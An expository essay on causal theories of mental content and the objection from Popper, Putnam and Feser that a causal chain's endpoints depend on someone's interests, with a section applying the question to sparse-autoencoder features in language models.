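# Causal theories of mental content and the objection that causal chains depend on our interests

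## What it is for an inner state to be about something

Causal theories of mental content are attempts in the philosophy of mind to explain how a thought can be about something. They share the idea that a thought is about dogs because dogs cause thoughts of that kind. Dennis Stampe did much to start the current discussion in 1977, and Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor developed the idea over the following decade. Karl Popper, Hilary Putnam and Edward Feser object that causes alone cannot determine what a thought is about. They argue that a causal chain has no endpoint of its own, so someone with interests has to pick one, and having interests already involves thinking about things. The question now also comes up in AI research, where people who study the insides of neural networks often report that an internal pattern represents, for example, a bridge or a person.

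### One belief and one mistake

Suppose Ann looks across a field, sees a dog, and comes to believe that a dog is there. Something in her brain has changed, presumably the firing of some group of neurons. Philosophers call that physical state the *vehicle* of the belief. The belief's *content* is what it is about, or what has to be so for it to be true, which in this case is that a dog is present. *Reference* is the link between part of a content and the things it picks out, so the "dog" part of Ann's belief refers to dogs. Although the vehicle is inside Ann's head and the content concerns an animal across the field, people do confuse the two, especially when they talk about machines.

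The next evening the light is poor and a fox stands at the far side of the field. The same neurons fire, and Ann again believes that a dog is there. This time she is wrong. Her state *misrepresents*, meaning that its content does not fit the situation. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, explains why philosophers find this puzzling. Whether Ann is right depends on what is standing in the field, but that seems to make no difference to how one group of neurons sets off another. Yet her mistake still explains why she calls "here, boy" and the animal bolts.

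Many philosophers hold that a state that could not be wrong would not be a representation at all, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) traces to Paul Grice. Grice's distinction between two senses of "means" explains why. In one sense, smoke in a forest means fire, and the spots on Colleen's face mean measles. If there was no fire, the smoke never meant fire in this sense. In the other sense, the sentence "Colleen has measles" means that she has measles even when she is well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, thoughts have the kind of meaning that sentences have, and a causal theorist must explain that kind of meaning by starting from something more like the meaning of smoke.

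Franz Brentano drew attention to aboutness in 1874 under the name *intentionality*, a technical term with no special connection to intending. A full theory of intentionality has to explain both why Ann's neural state has any content, when most physical states have none, and why its content is *dog* and not something else. Philosophers have spent more effort on the second problem, and the trouble with causal chains arises mainly there.

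### Lent content and a state's own content

Words get their content from the people who use them. "Cat" is about cats because English speakers use it to express thoughts about cats. Instruments work in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories, the height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on air pressure as well as temperature, so somebody could use the same column as a pressure gauge. Only the people who build and read the instrument determine which of the two it measures.

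Philosophers call content *derived* when something has it only because people give it that content, as with the percent sign or a stop sign. Content that a state has without anyone assigning it goes by several names, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists "underived", "original" and "intrinsic".

The content of Ann's belief seems underived. Nobody reads her neurons and assigns them a meaning, and if somebody did, that person's own thoughts would need content first. Shea makes the same point about the idea that Ann's concept of a dog gets its content from the images and smells it calls up in her. Perhaps it does, but then we have to explain how the images and smells get their content. So if anything has content, it seems that some states must have it without getting it from something else that has content.

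Causal theorists want to explain in non-mental terms where that first, unborrowed content comes from. Shea requires such an account to be non-semantic, non-mental and non-normative, so it cannot appeal to meanings, thoughts or facts about how things ought to be. It can appeal to causes, probabilities and evolutionary history, but not to "what Ann meant" or "what an observer would find interesting". Grice's own account of what speakers mean fails this standard because it appeals to what the speaker intends the audience to take from the words, and an intention is a mental state with its own content. His account may still be true, but it cannot be the final step in explaining content.

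Shea also distinguishes the question of what *makes it the case* that Ann's belief is about dogs from the question of how anyone could *tell*. This distinction is important to the argument about interests. All sorts of curiosity may guide a neuroscientist who is trying to find out, and this is no problem for a causal theory. A problem arises only if the curiosity, hers or someone else's, is part of what makes it the case that the belief is about dogs.

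### The causal idea and why it is too generous

An example of Stampe's illustrates the appeal of causal theories. Judy and Trudy are identical twins, and someone has a photograph of one of them. It resembles both equally, so resemblance cannot make it a photograph of Judy rather than Trudy. Apparently, it is a photograph of Judy because she was the twin in front of the camera. Causal theorists propose a similar account of what thoughts are about.

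The simplest version, which Fodor called the *crude causal theory*, holds that a state represents that an F is present if and only if an F's presence causes every occurrence of the state. Ann's belief would then be about dogs because dogs cause it. Garson remarks in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* that nobody accepts the theory in this form. It is still the best place to start, because its faults are plain and the more careful theories are largely attempts to repair them.

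Too many things cause the belief. The diagram shows a few of them, with an arrow for "causes":

```
dog's parents → dog ───────────────┐
                                   ├─→ light → retinal state → belief
fox's parents → fox at a distance ─┘
```

"Belief" here stands for the vehicle, the firing neurons. What its content is remains the question.

Suppose a dog causes a belief in Ann, and a fox at a distance causes the same belief. The causal theorist wants to call the first case correct and the second a mistake, but the crude theory gives no grounds for this. If foxes at a distance also cause the state, then it means *dog or fox at a distance*, and Ann's belief about the fox is true. The *disjunction problem* is the problem of explaining why the state means *dog* rather than *dog or fox at a distance* when both cause it. (A disjunction is a list joined by "or".) A wolf, a stuffed dog, a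 dose of LSD or a well-placed electrode might also cause the state. If each cause becomes part of what the state means, Ann cannot be wrong about dogs, and on Grice's view she would no longer be representing anything.

A causal theory needs a way to exclude unwanted causes even where nothing has gone wrong, though most presentations treat the problem as simply one of explaining error. The *Notes* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describe a case in which someone asks Ann "What kind of animal is named Fido?" and she thinks of a dog. The question causes her thought, but the thought is not a mistake, and nobody supposes that it is partly about the question.

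The dog reflects light, the light forms a pattern on Ann's retina, and the retina sets off the neurons. If any of these steps had been missing, Ann would not have formed the belief that evening. Why, then, is the belief about the dog and not about the state of her retina, or the photons on their way to it? *Perceiving the World Outside* (Schulte 2018) treats it as a basic fact that perception represents outside objects and not light waves or retinal images. Most people would agree, but it is difficult to find something in the causal facts that makes it so.

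The chain also runs back past the dog to its parents, without which there would have been no dog and no belief. Ann's belief is correlated with dogs in general, not with this particular pair of animals, but practically every dog has two dog parents. A theorist who counts only dependable causes will therefore have to count the parents too.

The *distality problem* is to explain why a state represents one link of the causal chain and not an earlier or later one. Philosophers call the nearer links, such as the retinal state, *proximal* causes, and the further ones, such as the dog, *distal* causes. Garson asks the narrower question of how a state can be about a distal object at all, and not about something nearer the brain. Much of the literature has worked on that version. For the objection about interests, it matters just as much why the state is not about a cause further back than the dog,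 since a chain with no natural stopping place can be traced in either direction without reaching one.

Solving one of these two problems may not solve the other. On a given evening, either the fox or the dog could be there without the other, whereas the dog and the light it reflects are present on the same occasion. A theorist who counts only what causes the belief at close range and in good light may well exclude the fox, but this doesn't exclude the retina, which is involved whether the light is good or bad.

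Shea regards both as forms of a larger problem, how to get contents that are definite enough, and he adds a third form. Even if everyone agrees that Ann's belief is about the animal in the field, that animal is a dog, a mammal, and a medium-sized brown furry thing, and we still have to explain which of these she represents it as. Garson calls this the "vertical" problem, to distinguish it from the "horizontal" problem about links in the chain.

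### Features in a neural network

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units, or "neurons", with a numerical weight on each connection between them. Each unit adds up its inputs according to the weights, transforms the total, and passes the result on, while training adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs improve (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). A language model is a network first trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Given an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called an *activation vector*.

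Researchers want to know how such a list relates to the input text. Looking at single units seldom helps, because most respond to several unrelated things. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, gives the usual explanation: a model encodes more properties than it has units, so the encodings overlap, and a property corresponds to a pattern across many units. Geometrically, the pattern is a direction in the space of possible activation vectors. Here, a *feature* is such a direction or pattern when researchers treat it as a unit of representation.

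Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write the idea as a sum. For an input text $x$, the activation vector is

$$f(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \dots + z_M(x)\,a_M$$

where each $a_i$ is a direction and each number $z_i(x)$ measures how active that direction is for this text. $M$ can be far larger than the length of the vector, but for any one text nearly all of the $z_i(x)$ are zero. Their example is a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon. A handful of active directions might then correspond to tennis, to each of the two players, to an event in England and to a lopsided result.

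Nobody knows the directions in advance. To look for them, researchers train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, on a large set of activation vectors while leaving the original model unchanged. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the two steps. An encoder turns the activation vector $h$ into a much longer list, $z = f(W_e h + b_e)$, and a decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the original, $\hat{h} = g(W_d z + b_d)$. (Here $f$ and $g$ are fixed functions, and training adjusts the numbers in the $W$s and $b$s.) Training rewards the autoencoder for copying $h$ closely. Since $z$ is long enough for the autoencoder to pass its input straight through, researchers also penalise it for using many entries of $z$ at once. It therefore has to rebuild each vector from a few entries in a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a candidate feature,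 and people label it mostly by looking at the texts that activate it most.

Grindrod recounts how researchers working on Claude, Anthropic's language model, found a feature they associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. When they raised its activity by hand (*steering*), Claude would talk only about the bridge and even identified itself as the bridge. It is less clear how far sparse autoencoders recover units that the model itself uses. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes that researchers still debate how well they work, and two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point can learn different features. Peng and colleagues find more stability than this suggests. About 70% of the features in their autoencoders with roughly 4,000 entries had a match in every larger one they trained, up to 131,072 entries.

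Even if the features are completely stable, we still need to explain what it means for one of them to represent the Golden Gate Bridge. Part of the difficulty is verbal. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers sometimes use "feature" for the direction inside the model (the vehicle) and sometimes for the property in the input (the content). *Position* (2025), which recommends sparse autoencoders as a tool for discovery, instead uses "feature" for the activity of a single unit and "concept" for a description in ordinary language. If "feature" means the vehicle, then "the bridge feature" only names a direction, and we still have to ask whether that direction is about a bridge.

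The question about Ann's neurons also arises for the bridge feature. A bridge stands in San Francisco, people look at it and write about it, somebody types a sentence that mentions it, and the feature becomes active. The feature could be about the bridge, what people say about it, or certain words in the text. Peng and colleagues describe one of their features as measuring the extent to which a text discusses cats, which, taken literally, is a property of the text rather than of cats. If texts about another red suspension bridge also activate the bridge feature, the model may have confused the two bridges, or the feature may have been about red suspension bridges all along.

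A researcher who labels the feature "Golden Gate Bridge" has chosen the bridge from among the things in the causal chain. People make the same kind of choice when they read a column of mercury as a temperature, and the column's content comes from their reading of it. If the feature has content of its own, something other than the label must pick out the bridge from everything else in the chain.

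## The objection from Popper, Putnam and Feser

Karl Popper argued in 1953 that causes cannot determine which event in a causal chain is the thing represented and which is the representation, either in a machine or in a person, and that somebody has to decide this. Hilary Putnam reached a similar conclusion about forty years later, apparently without knowing of Popper's argument, and Edward Feser has since brought the two arguments together. The three disagree about what the mind is, but most of their case against causal theories doesn't depend on that.

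### Popper's letters to Hayek

Popper was still writing the paper that sets out the objection when he applied it to *The Sensory Order*, a book by his friend, the economist Friedrich Hayek. The book explains perception as a kind of sorting by the nervous system. Hayek sent him a copy in late 1952, and *The Mind-Body Problem and Social Evolution* (Birner, 2002) quotes Popper's letter to him of 2 December. Popper writes that the book is probably the sketch of a causal theory of the mind, and that he thinks he can show that no such theory is true. He then narrows the claim, saying he can show that a causal theory of human language is impossible but cannot show the same for perception.

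Feser (2011), in *Hayek, Popper, and the Causal Theory of the Mind*, maintains that neither Hayek nor any later causal theorist has answered Popper. In a second letter that Feser quotes, from January 1953, Popper is again friendly to Hayek. He praises Hayek's book as a theory of the part of the mind below language, and insists only that no physiological account can explain how people describe things and argue about them.

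Ann's belief that there is a dog in the field comes from perception, and causal theorists usually start with cases like hers. So by Popper's own account, his argument does not apply to the simplest version of their theory. But it may apply more widely than he claimed. If the causal chain from a cat to a word has no beginning or end independent of our interests, it is hard to see why the chain from a cat to a neural state should have them. Putnam and Feser both make the objection without exempting perception.

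Hayek drafted a reply called "Within Systems and About Systems" but never finished it. The draft is now in print in Hayek (2017), *The Sensory Order and Other Writings on the Foundations of Theoretical Psychology*. It breaks off partway through an attempt to show how a system of causes could describe something. Birner infers that Hayek stopped because he could not do what Popper had said was impossible. Birner may be right, but Hayek himself recalled only that the work was "excruciatingly difficult" and that nobody he showed it to seemed to understand it.

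Hayek's draft addressed a different problem from Popper's. Hayek argues that a system can model only systems that are sufficiently simpler than itself, so it can never fully describe itself. On his account, a purely causal mind would therefore run into the same difficulties that lead people to deny that minds are purely causal. Feser replies that Popper was asking how a physical system could describe anything, even a cat, not whether a mind could describe itself. Hayek also uses words like "map", "model" and "representation" throughout the draft, which a causal theory has to explain.

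### The machine that says "Mike"

The paper that Popper had promised Hayek, *Language and the Body-Mind Problem* (1953), was only a few pages long. In it, Popper distinguishes four things that people do with language: they express their own state, signal to others, describe, and argue. He took the first three from the psychologist Karl Bühler and added the fourth. Describing and arguing require a speaker who means to speak about something, and Popper claims that a theory in terms of physical causes can cover only expressing and signalling.

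Popper's first argument concerns machines in general. A wall thermometer expresses its own state and signals to anyone who looks at it. If it also seems to describe the room, Popper attributes the description to its maker, just as we attribute a letter to its writer and not to the pen. He thinks the same is true of more complex machines. Suppose a machine with a lens and a speaker names whatever medium-sized object someone puts in front of it, sometimes answers "I don't know", and occasionally complains of being tired. In Popper's view the machine still describes nothing, and anyone who thinks otherwise is like a person who doesn't know how a radio works and thinks it is arguing with him.

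This argument is fairly weak. It relies on the fact that we stop crediting a machine with descriptions once we understand how it works, but we might react the same way to a complete account of Ann's brain. Popper argues that two things can be physically alike and still differ, since one of two identical pound notes may be a forgery. That's true, but the note is a forgery because of where it came from. A causal theorist can likewise say that the content of thoughts depends on their causal history, even if nobody could work out that history from the present state of the brain.

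Popper says he has stronger reasons, which he presents using a simpler machine that says "Mike" every time it detects a ginger cat. Suppose the cat is called Mike. The machine then seems to be a working model of the causal theory, since Mike causes the word "Mike", and "Mike" names Mike.

Popper thinks it naive to say that this chain of events begins with the cat and ends with the word. The machine can respond to Mike only if it is in a state of readiness before he walks in, so the chain, if it begins anywhere, begins before the cat appears. It also continues after the word, because the machine enters a further state after speaking. And we could count the machine's whole reaction as the name, or only the last part of the sound, "Ike". Popper concludes that "our interpretation" makes the cat and the word the two ends of the chain. He adds that the same is true of a human being who sees the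 cat and says "Mike", if we consider only the causes.

Popper is surely right that the chain has no first or last member that matters here. But he concludes that naming is not a causal relation and that no causal model could ever amount to it, and this doesn't follow. A line of descent has no natural beginning or end either, at least none that matters to Ann, yet exactly one woman is her mother's mother, and that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. So a chain can lack ends and still contain a definite relation between two of its members. Popper needs the further claim that no causal relation picks out the cat in the way that "mother's mother" picks out the grandmother. He asserts this in 1953, but his point about ends does not establish it.

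He thinks a causal chain is not enough for a speaker to use "Mike" as a name. The speaker must also know that it is the cat's name by convention, and intend to use it that way. This is plausible for words. But a causal theorist can agree that words get their content from what speakers know and intend, and apply the causal theory only to that knowledge and intention. The Mike example is a problem for her only if the same difficulty also arises for the thought "there's Mike", which doesn't depend on a convention.

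According to Birner, Popper later argued in *The Self and Its Brain* that if language only expresses and signals, then statements are neither true nor false and arguments are neither valid nor invalid. We could then no longer distinguish a rational argument from propaganda or verbal intimidation. Similarly, a causal account of Ann's belief has to allow for her mistake about the fox.

### Putnam's pressure cooker

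Popper's argument is about earlier and later links in a chain, while Putnam's is mostly about causes that act together. In *A Theory of Reference*, a chapter of *Renewing Philosophy*, Putnam (1992) criticises the causal theory that Jerry Fodor had recently published. Most of the chapter is about the details of Fodor's theory, but one part applies to any theory that says a thought is about what causes it, because there Putnam questions the word "cause".

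Suppose a pressure cooker explodes because its valve is stuck. We would say that the stuck valve caused the explosion. But the cooker would also not have exploded if the vessel had had a hole in it, because the steam would have escaped. We would never say that the absence of holes caused the explosion, although an engineer would confirm that it was just as necessary. Putnam calls it a *contributory cause*, meaning a factor without which the effect would not have occurred, whether or not we would call it "the cause". The stuck valve is also a contributory cause, and it is the one we call "the cause".

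Feser (2011), in *Putnam on causation, intentionality, and Aristotle*, quotes an earlier book in which Putnam explains why we treat the cooker's valve and wall so differently. He says they play exactly the same role in the physics, but the valve's job was to let the steam out and the wall's job was to keep it in, so only the valve failed. When we ask why the cooker exploded, we want to know why it exploded *instead of working properly*. We could ask why it exploded instead of leaking through a hole in the side, and the answer would be that the side had no hole, but nobody is interested in that question.

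In Putnam's other example, John's doctor tells him that he has high blood pressure and should exercise and change his diet. John ignores this for years and has a heart attack. We will say that his habits caused it if we are wondering what would have happened had he listened to the doctor, and that his blood pressure caused it if we are wondering what would have happened had he never had high blood pressure. Both answers are sensible, and nothing about John's arteries differs between them. Putnam calls the everyday notion of a cause *interest-relative*, meaning that it depends on what the people describing a situation want to know or do. He credits the observation to Hart and Honoré, who made it many years earlier.

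He doesn't think this makes causes imaginary. The valve really was stuck, and once we settle what we are asking, some answers are true and others are false.

Ann's belief, too, had several contributory causes. The dog was one, but she also needed enough daylight, clear air between her and the dog, and working eyes, and she must have learned earlier what dogs look like. A causal theorist who says simply that the dog caused the belief seems to be doing what we do when we blame the valve.

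The causal theorist could instead use the neutral notion of a contributory cause, which doesn't depend on anyone's interests. But then she has to count the daylight, the eyes and the learning as causes too, so she has the same excess of causes as the crude theory. Putnam argues that Fodor's theory, read this way, picks out the wrong cause. So a causal theorist seems to have to either admit too many causes or use a notion of cause that already depends on our interests.

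Putnam then argues that nobody can be interested in a thing, "in this sense", without being able to think about it. The person who asks about the explosion must be able to think about cookers and what they are supposed to do. If a theory of how thoughts can be about things relies on the everyday notion of a cause, it presupposes people who can already think about things.

The examples show that our interests decide which contributory cause we mention when we explain explosions and heart attacks, but not that only our interests can distinguish one contributory cause from the rest. Ann's belief comes and goes with the dog, for example, while her eyes and the clear air are there all day. This difference between the causes doesn't depend on our interests. It doesn't solve the causal theorist's problem, because the light from the dog also comes and goes with the belief. But it does suggest that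 the theorist has more ways to distinguish causes than the pressure cooker example implies.

### Feser's charge of circularity

Feser (2008), in *Some brief arguments for dualism, Part V*, says his version is in the same spirit as Popper's and Putnam's but differs somewhat from both. His example is a long chain of events in a house. Someone flips a switch, current flows to a ceiling lamp, and light from the lamp bounces off a cat on a mat and into an observer's eyes. Groups of neurons in the observer's brain fire one after another. The observer goes to the refrigerator to get the cat some milk, drops the bottle, cuts an ankle on the glass, yelps, and kicks the cat.

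Suppose that one of the brain processes along the way is the thought that the cat is on the mat. A causal theorist will say that it is about the cat because the cat's presence caused it in the right way. Feser asks why the relevant part of the chain should start with the cat rather than with the switch, or with the arrival of some photon at the midpoint between the cat and the observer's left retina. He also asks why it should stop at that brain process rather than at the next one, at the walk to the refrigerator, or at a piece of glass sliding across the floor. People care about cats and thoughts and not about single photons or bits of glass, but Feser says this is a fact about people and not about the physical world.

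A causal theorist has to explain why Ann's neural state represents anything at all when other effects of the same cat do not. The piece of glass also has a cat among its causes, and nobody thinks it represents a cat. Causal theorists usually take it for granted that the neural state represents something and ask what it represents, which is the separate question about the far end of the chain.

Feser says that causation itself doesn't depend on minds. On his view, the sequence from the switch to the kick would have happened in the same way whatever anyone thought about it, and only the status of one event as "the beginning" and another as "the end" depends on our interests. Putnam goes further. He thinks the everyday notion of causation reflects our interests even when we talk about rocks. The objection to causal theories doesn't depend on this stronger claim, because someone who thinks causation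 is entirely objective can still ask what makes the thought about the cat rather than about one of its other causes.

Causal theories explain content by a causal relation between a thing and a state. If only someone's interests can determine which thing and which state, then the explanation is circular, as Feser says, because interests themselves have content. It makes little difference whose interests they are. If they are Ann's own, then her thoughts about dogs depend on other thoughts of hers. If they belong to a neuroscientist who studies her, then Ann's belief has only derived content, like the mercury in a thermometer, and we still have to explain the content of the neuroscientist's thoughts.

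Feser concludes that nobody can specify the causal relations except in terms of how certain mental states represent them. This might mean that nobody can describe the relation between Ann and the dog without thinking about it and having some interest in it. That's true, but the same is true of describing a volcano, and volcanoes don't depend on the interests of geologists. Or it might mean that, apart from interests, nothing *makes* the dog the right cause. This is clearly what Feser has in mind, and it would be a serious problem for causal theories, but it is much harder to show. The long story about the cat and the milk shows that we could have started or stopped elsewhere in describing the chain, but it doesn't show that every starting point is an equally good candidate for what the thought is about.

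### The argument in numbered steps

The strongest version of the argument these texts support relies on Feser's limited claim about interests instead of Putnam's broader one. It is about what makes a state have its content, not how anyone finds out what that content is.

1. According to a causal theory, Ann's state is about dogs because dogs, and not the other things that cause it, stand in the right causal relation to it.
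2. Her state has a great many contributory causes. Some come before the dog, some come between the dog and the state, and some act alongside the dog. The state also has effects of its own, so the chain doesn't end with it.
3. Causal facts alone do not single out the dog from all these causes, or Ann's state from the other effects of the dog.
4. So if the dog is singled out at all, it is someone's interests that do it.
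5. To have an interest of this kind, one must already be able to think about something.
6. So a causal theory works only if there are already states with content.
7. A theory of where unborrowed content comes from cannot assume that there are already states with content.
8. So no causal theory explains where unborrowed content comes from.

This contains three different charges against causal theories, and it is possible to accept some of them without the others.

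Popper objects that causal chains have no intrinsic ends. This claim is part of step 2, and there is little point in disputing it. But it does not by itself undermine a causal theory. The theorist needs a definite relation between the dog and the state, and, as the grandmother example showed, there can be one even if the chain goes on forever in both directions.

Putnam claims that our interests determine which contributory cause we single out as "the cause". This supports steps 3 and 4. A causal theorist could accept his claim as an account of how people talk about pressure cookers, but decline to use that notion of a cause in her theory. She would then need another way to exclude the daylight, the retina and the dog's parents.

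The remaining charge, step 5, is that interests presuppose content. Putnam makes it too. Whether it is true depends on what "interest" means. If Ann is curious about why her pressure cooker exploded, she must be able to think about it. But getting water is in a houseplant's interest, and houseplants presumably don't think about anything. Putnam's qualification "in this sense" seems intended to set such cases aside. So step 5 would not apply to a theory that could single out the dog by what is good or bad for Ann, or by what helped her ancestors to survive. Putnam has separate arguments against theories that appeal to evolution.

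The argument therefore depends mostly on steps 3 and 4. Step 4 follows from step 3 only if nothing besides causes and interests could single out the dog, and only if we don't count the plant's kind of interest. Perhaps nothing singles out the dog, and Ann's state has no content as definite as *dog*. The "if" in step 4 allows for this, but it would be a problem for a causal theorist, who set out to explain why the content is *dog* and not something else.

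Step 3 covers every kind of causal fact, including facts about laws, about what would have happened in other circumstances, and about the distant past. Feser believes he can defend it for all of them. He argues that every causal theory, however complicated, has to say which event does the representing and which event it represents, and that nothing in a purposeless physical world marks out either one. He tells a reader who asks about evolution that it doesn't help, because making the chain millions of years longer doesn't give it a beginning. But this repeats the point about ends, and a theorist who offers a definite causal relation isn't claiming that the chain has any. Feser presents the argument as a proof that materialism fails in principle, but it seems to fall short of that. It works better as a challenge to say which causal fact singles out the dog, and to show that this fact is the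 relevant one regardless of anyone's interests.

### Sellars's reply and the question of dualism

Popper subtitled his 1953 paper "A Restatement of Interactionism". Interactionism is a form of *dualism*, the view that minds are something over and above physical things, and it holds that minds and bodies affect each other. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars thought that much of Popper's argument was correct but that dualism did not follow from it.

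Sellars (1954), in *A Note on Popper's Argument for Dualism*, agrees that we cannot define "this expression is about that thing" in terms of physical causes. But he says this leads to dualism only if Popper also assumes that such statements *describe* something, as "the Moon is round" describes the Moon, so that there are facts about aboutness in addition to all the physical facts. Sellars rejects this assumption and compares talk about meaning with talk about obligation. If Jones says that we ought to keep our undertakings, Smith may well reply "that's a fact", but few people would conclude that Jones is describing an extra kind of thing in the world. Sellars thinks that when we say what an expression means, we are showing someone how people use it by giving an equivalent they already know. If I tell you that "chien" means dog, I am helping you use a French word, not reporting a special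 relation between a sound and an animal.

In *A Note on the Body-Mind Problem* (1955), Popper answers that he never said anything about definitions. He thinks arguments about what can be defined are nearly always irrelevant, and he offers to recant publicly any theory of his that depends on one. His claim was that no causal physical *theory* of describing and arguing is possible. Nobody can define "chair" in the vocabulary of particle physics, yet chairs consist only of particles. Aboutness might likewise be indefinable in causal terms and still consist only of causes. Popper had claimed in 1953 that aboutness could not consist only of causes.

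So Popper is right about what he wrote. But in the same reply he agrees with Sellars that a statement of the form "E is about x" usually does not describe in the way that "the Moon is round" does, though he makes an exception for remarks like "my last lecture was about probability". This seems to be a large concession. If "'Mike' is the name of that cat" doesn't normally describe anything, we shouldn't be surprised or worried if we can't find what it describes in the causal chain. Popper says he doesn't deny that Sellars's view is relevant to his own, but he doesn't explain how he would deal with it.

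Sellars's reply is of little use to causal theorists, though. They believe it is a fact that Ann's state is about dogs, and they want to explain what makes it so. Sellars avoids dualism by denying that statements like "Ann's state is about dogs" describe anything, which leaves causal theorists with no fact to explain. His account also applies most easily to public words, where one speaker can offer another an equivalent. It is less clear how it would apply to a state of Ann's brain that nobody is translating.

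The exchange does show that one can accept a large part of the objection without being a dualist. The claim that minds are non-physical is not among the eight steps. Steps 2 and 3 are about causes, step 5 is about what it takes to have an interest, and step 7 is only about what a theory of unborrowed content is supposed to do. Popper lists the falsity of physical determinism as an assumption of his paper, but he doesn't seem to use it in the passage about Mike. He needs it for his later claim that grasping a contradiction can lead a person to start a chain of physical events that had no sufficient physical cause.

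Feser gets to dualism by adding the premise that a materialist has only causal relations with which to explain the mind. He thinks the only way to block the argument is to accept Aristotle's view that natural things are by nature directed towards ends, and that this would also mean giving up materialism. Putnam accepted neither this view of nature nor dualism. He settled for a form of pragmatism, but still thought that causal theories of content failed.

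## Fixing the endpoint by laws, counterfactuals or probabilities

The objection from Popper, Putnam and Feser relies on the claim that causal facts alone do not single out the dog from the other causes of Ann's belief. The direct answer is to name a causal fact that does. Dretske looked for what her state makes certain. Fodor asked which of the state's causes the others depend on, and several later theorists compare probabilities. None of them openly appeals to anyone's interests.

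### Dretske and certainty

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske explained content by means of information, and information by means of probability. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, give his definition. A state R carries the information that S if and only if, given certain background conditions,

$$P(S \mid R) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(S) < 1$$

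The first expression is the probability of S given R. So Ann's state carries the information that a dog is present if, in those conditions, the state makes it certain that one is. The second clause excludes anything that was already certain.

A state that makes it certain that a dog is present also makes it certain that a mammal is present. Dretske therefore added a condition. As Roche and Sober roughly put it in *Disjunction and Distality*, the content must be logically stronger than anything else the state makes certain. "There is a dog" entails "there is a mammal", but not the other way round, so this condition selects *dog* as the content, whereas the crude causal theory could not choose between the two.

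However, the definition seems to make error impossible. If Ann's state makes it certain that a dog is present, she can't be in that state when there is only a fox. Dretske replied that the probability has to be 1 only while she is learning. During that time, a teacher makes sure that only dogs set off the state. Afterwards the state has its content, and if a fox sets it off, Ann is mistaken.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two of Fodor's objections to this. The first is that learning has no clear end, since children use a word both rightly and wrongly for a long time before they settle on the correct use. The second, more serious objection is that if a fox had appeared at the far side of the field just before Ann finished her training, it would have set off the state too, so we could just as well say that she had learned to detect dogs or foxes at a distance. Replying that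 her teacher meant her to learn about dogs would make the theory circular in the way that Feser describes, because an intention already has content.

Stampe had appealed to normal conditions, which don't require a teacher. A tree adds a ring each year if the weather is normal, so twelve rings mean twelve years, even though a terrible year may leave no ring. Perhaps Ann's state likewise means whatever causes it in good light with nothing in the way. Fodor objected that the state could then mean *dog in good light*. He also asked why a state that means *dog* when the light is good should still mean *dog* at dusk, when foxes also cause it. The causal facts about dusk are as real as those about noon, and the theorist needs a reason to prefer noon other than our own preference for it.

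Normal conditions don't exclude the retina either, because it is involved at noon too. But Dretske's definition offers a way to exclude it. A dog produces different patterns on Ann's retina depending on how far away it is and which way it faces. If all these patterns lead to the same belief, the belief doesn't make any one of them certain, although it may still make it certain that a dog is there. It would then carry the information that a dog is there without carrying the information that a particular pattern occurred.

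A referee suggested a similar idea to Roche and Sober. They point out that we can join the patterns with "or" and treat them as one candidate. They also prove that in an ordinary causal chain, a state that makes a further link certain also makes the nearer link certain. Roughly, if the belief sometimes occurred without any of the patterns, then on those occasions it would be no evidence of a dog, and the dog's presence would not be certain. So if Ann's belief makes it certain that a dog is present, it also makes it certain that one of the patterns occurred. We can't use Dretske's extra condition to choose between these two candidates, because neither entails the other.

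### Fodor's dependence between laws

Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence starts from the idea that foxes cause Ann's "dog" state only because dogs do. The state means *dog*, according to the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that dogs cause the state.
2. If anything else actually causes the state, it does so only because dogs do, and dogs don't cause it only because the other thing does.
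3. This dependence holds at a single time and is not a matter of what came first.

Fodor uses "law" to mean a generalisation that can have exceptions, such as a geologist's claim that, other things being equal, rocks of one layer lie below rocks of another. He does not mean something like a law of physics.

To apply the second condition, we imagine breaking one causal connection and ask whether the other survives. If dogs stopped causing Ann's state, distant foxes would presumably stop causing it too, because they cause it only by being mistaken for dogs. But if foxes stopped causing it, perhaps because Ann bought better glasses, dogs would still cause it. So the fox connection depends on the dog connection and not vice versa, which is why the belief about the fox is an error. The question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" also causes thoughts of dogs only because dogs do, so the theory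 excludes it too, although nobody has made a mistake. The theory also excludes *dog or fox*, since dogs could still cause the state even if it were no longer true that dogs or foxes did.

The third condition deals with cases where the dependence is historical. After Pavlov's training, a bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first. Salivation doesn't mean *food*, at least not in the way a thought does. Or suppose somebody came to apply a concept to dogs by first looking at foxes. We wouldn't want the concept to mean *fox* for that reason. Fodor therefore counts only what would happen now if we broke a connection now.

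The theory needs no teacher and no choice of normal conditions, and it seems to give the right answer about foxes. But it has the same difficulty with the retina. Suppose for simplicity that dogs cause Ann's state through a single retinal pattern. If the pattern stopped causing the state, dogs would stop causing it too. But if dogs came to look different, they would stop causing the state and the old pattern would still cause it. So the link between dogs and the state depends on the link between the pattern and the state, and not the reverse. By Fodor's conditions, the state then means the pattern.

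In reality, dogs cause the state through many patterns and through barks. We can break the link between any one of these and the state without stopping dogs from causing it. But each of these links would also survive if dogs came to look and sound different. No connection is then basic, in the sense that all the others depend on it, so the theory gives the state no content. If we count the whole range of patterns and sounds as one cause, then that cause, rather than the dog, is again the basic one.

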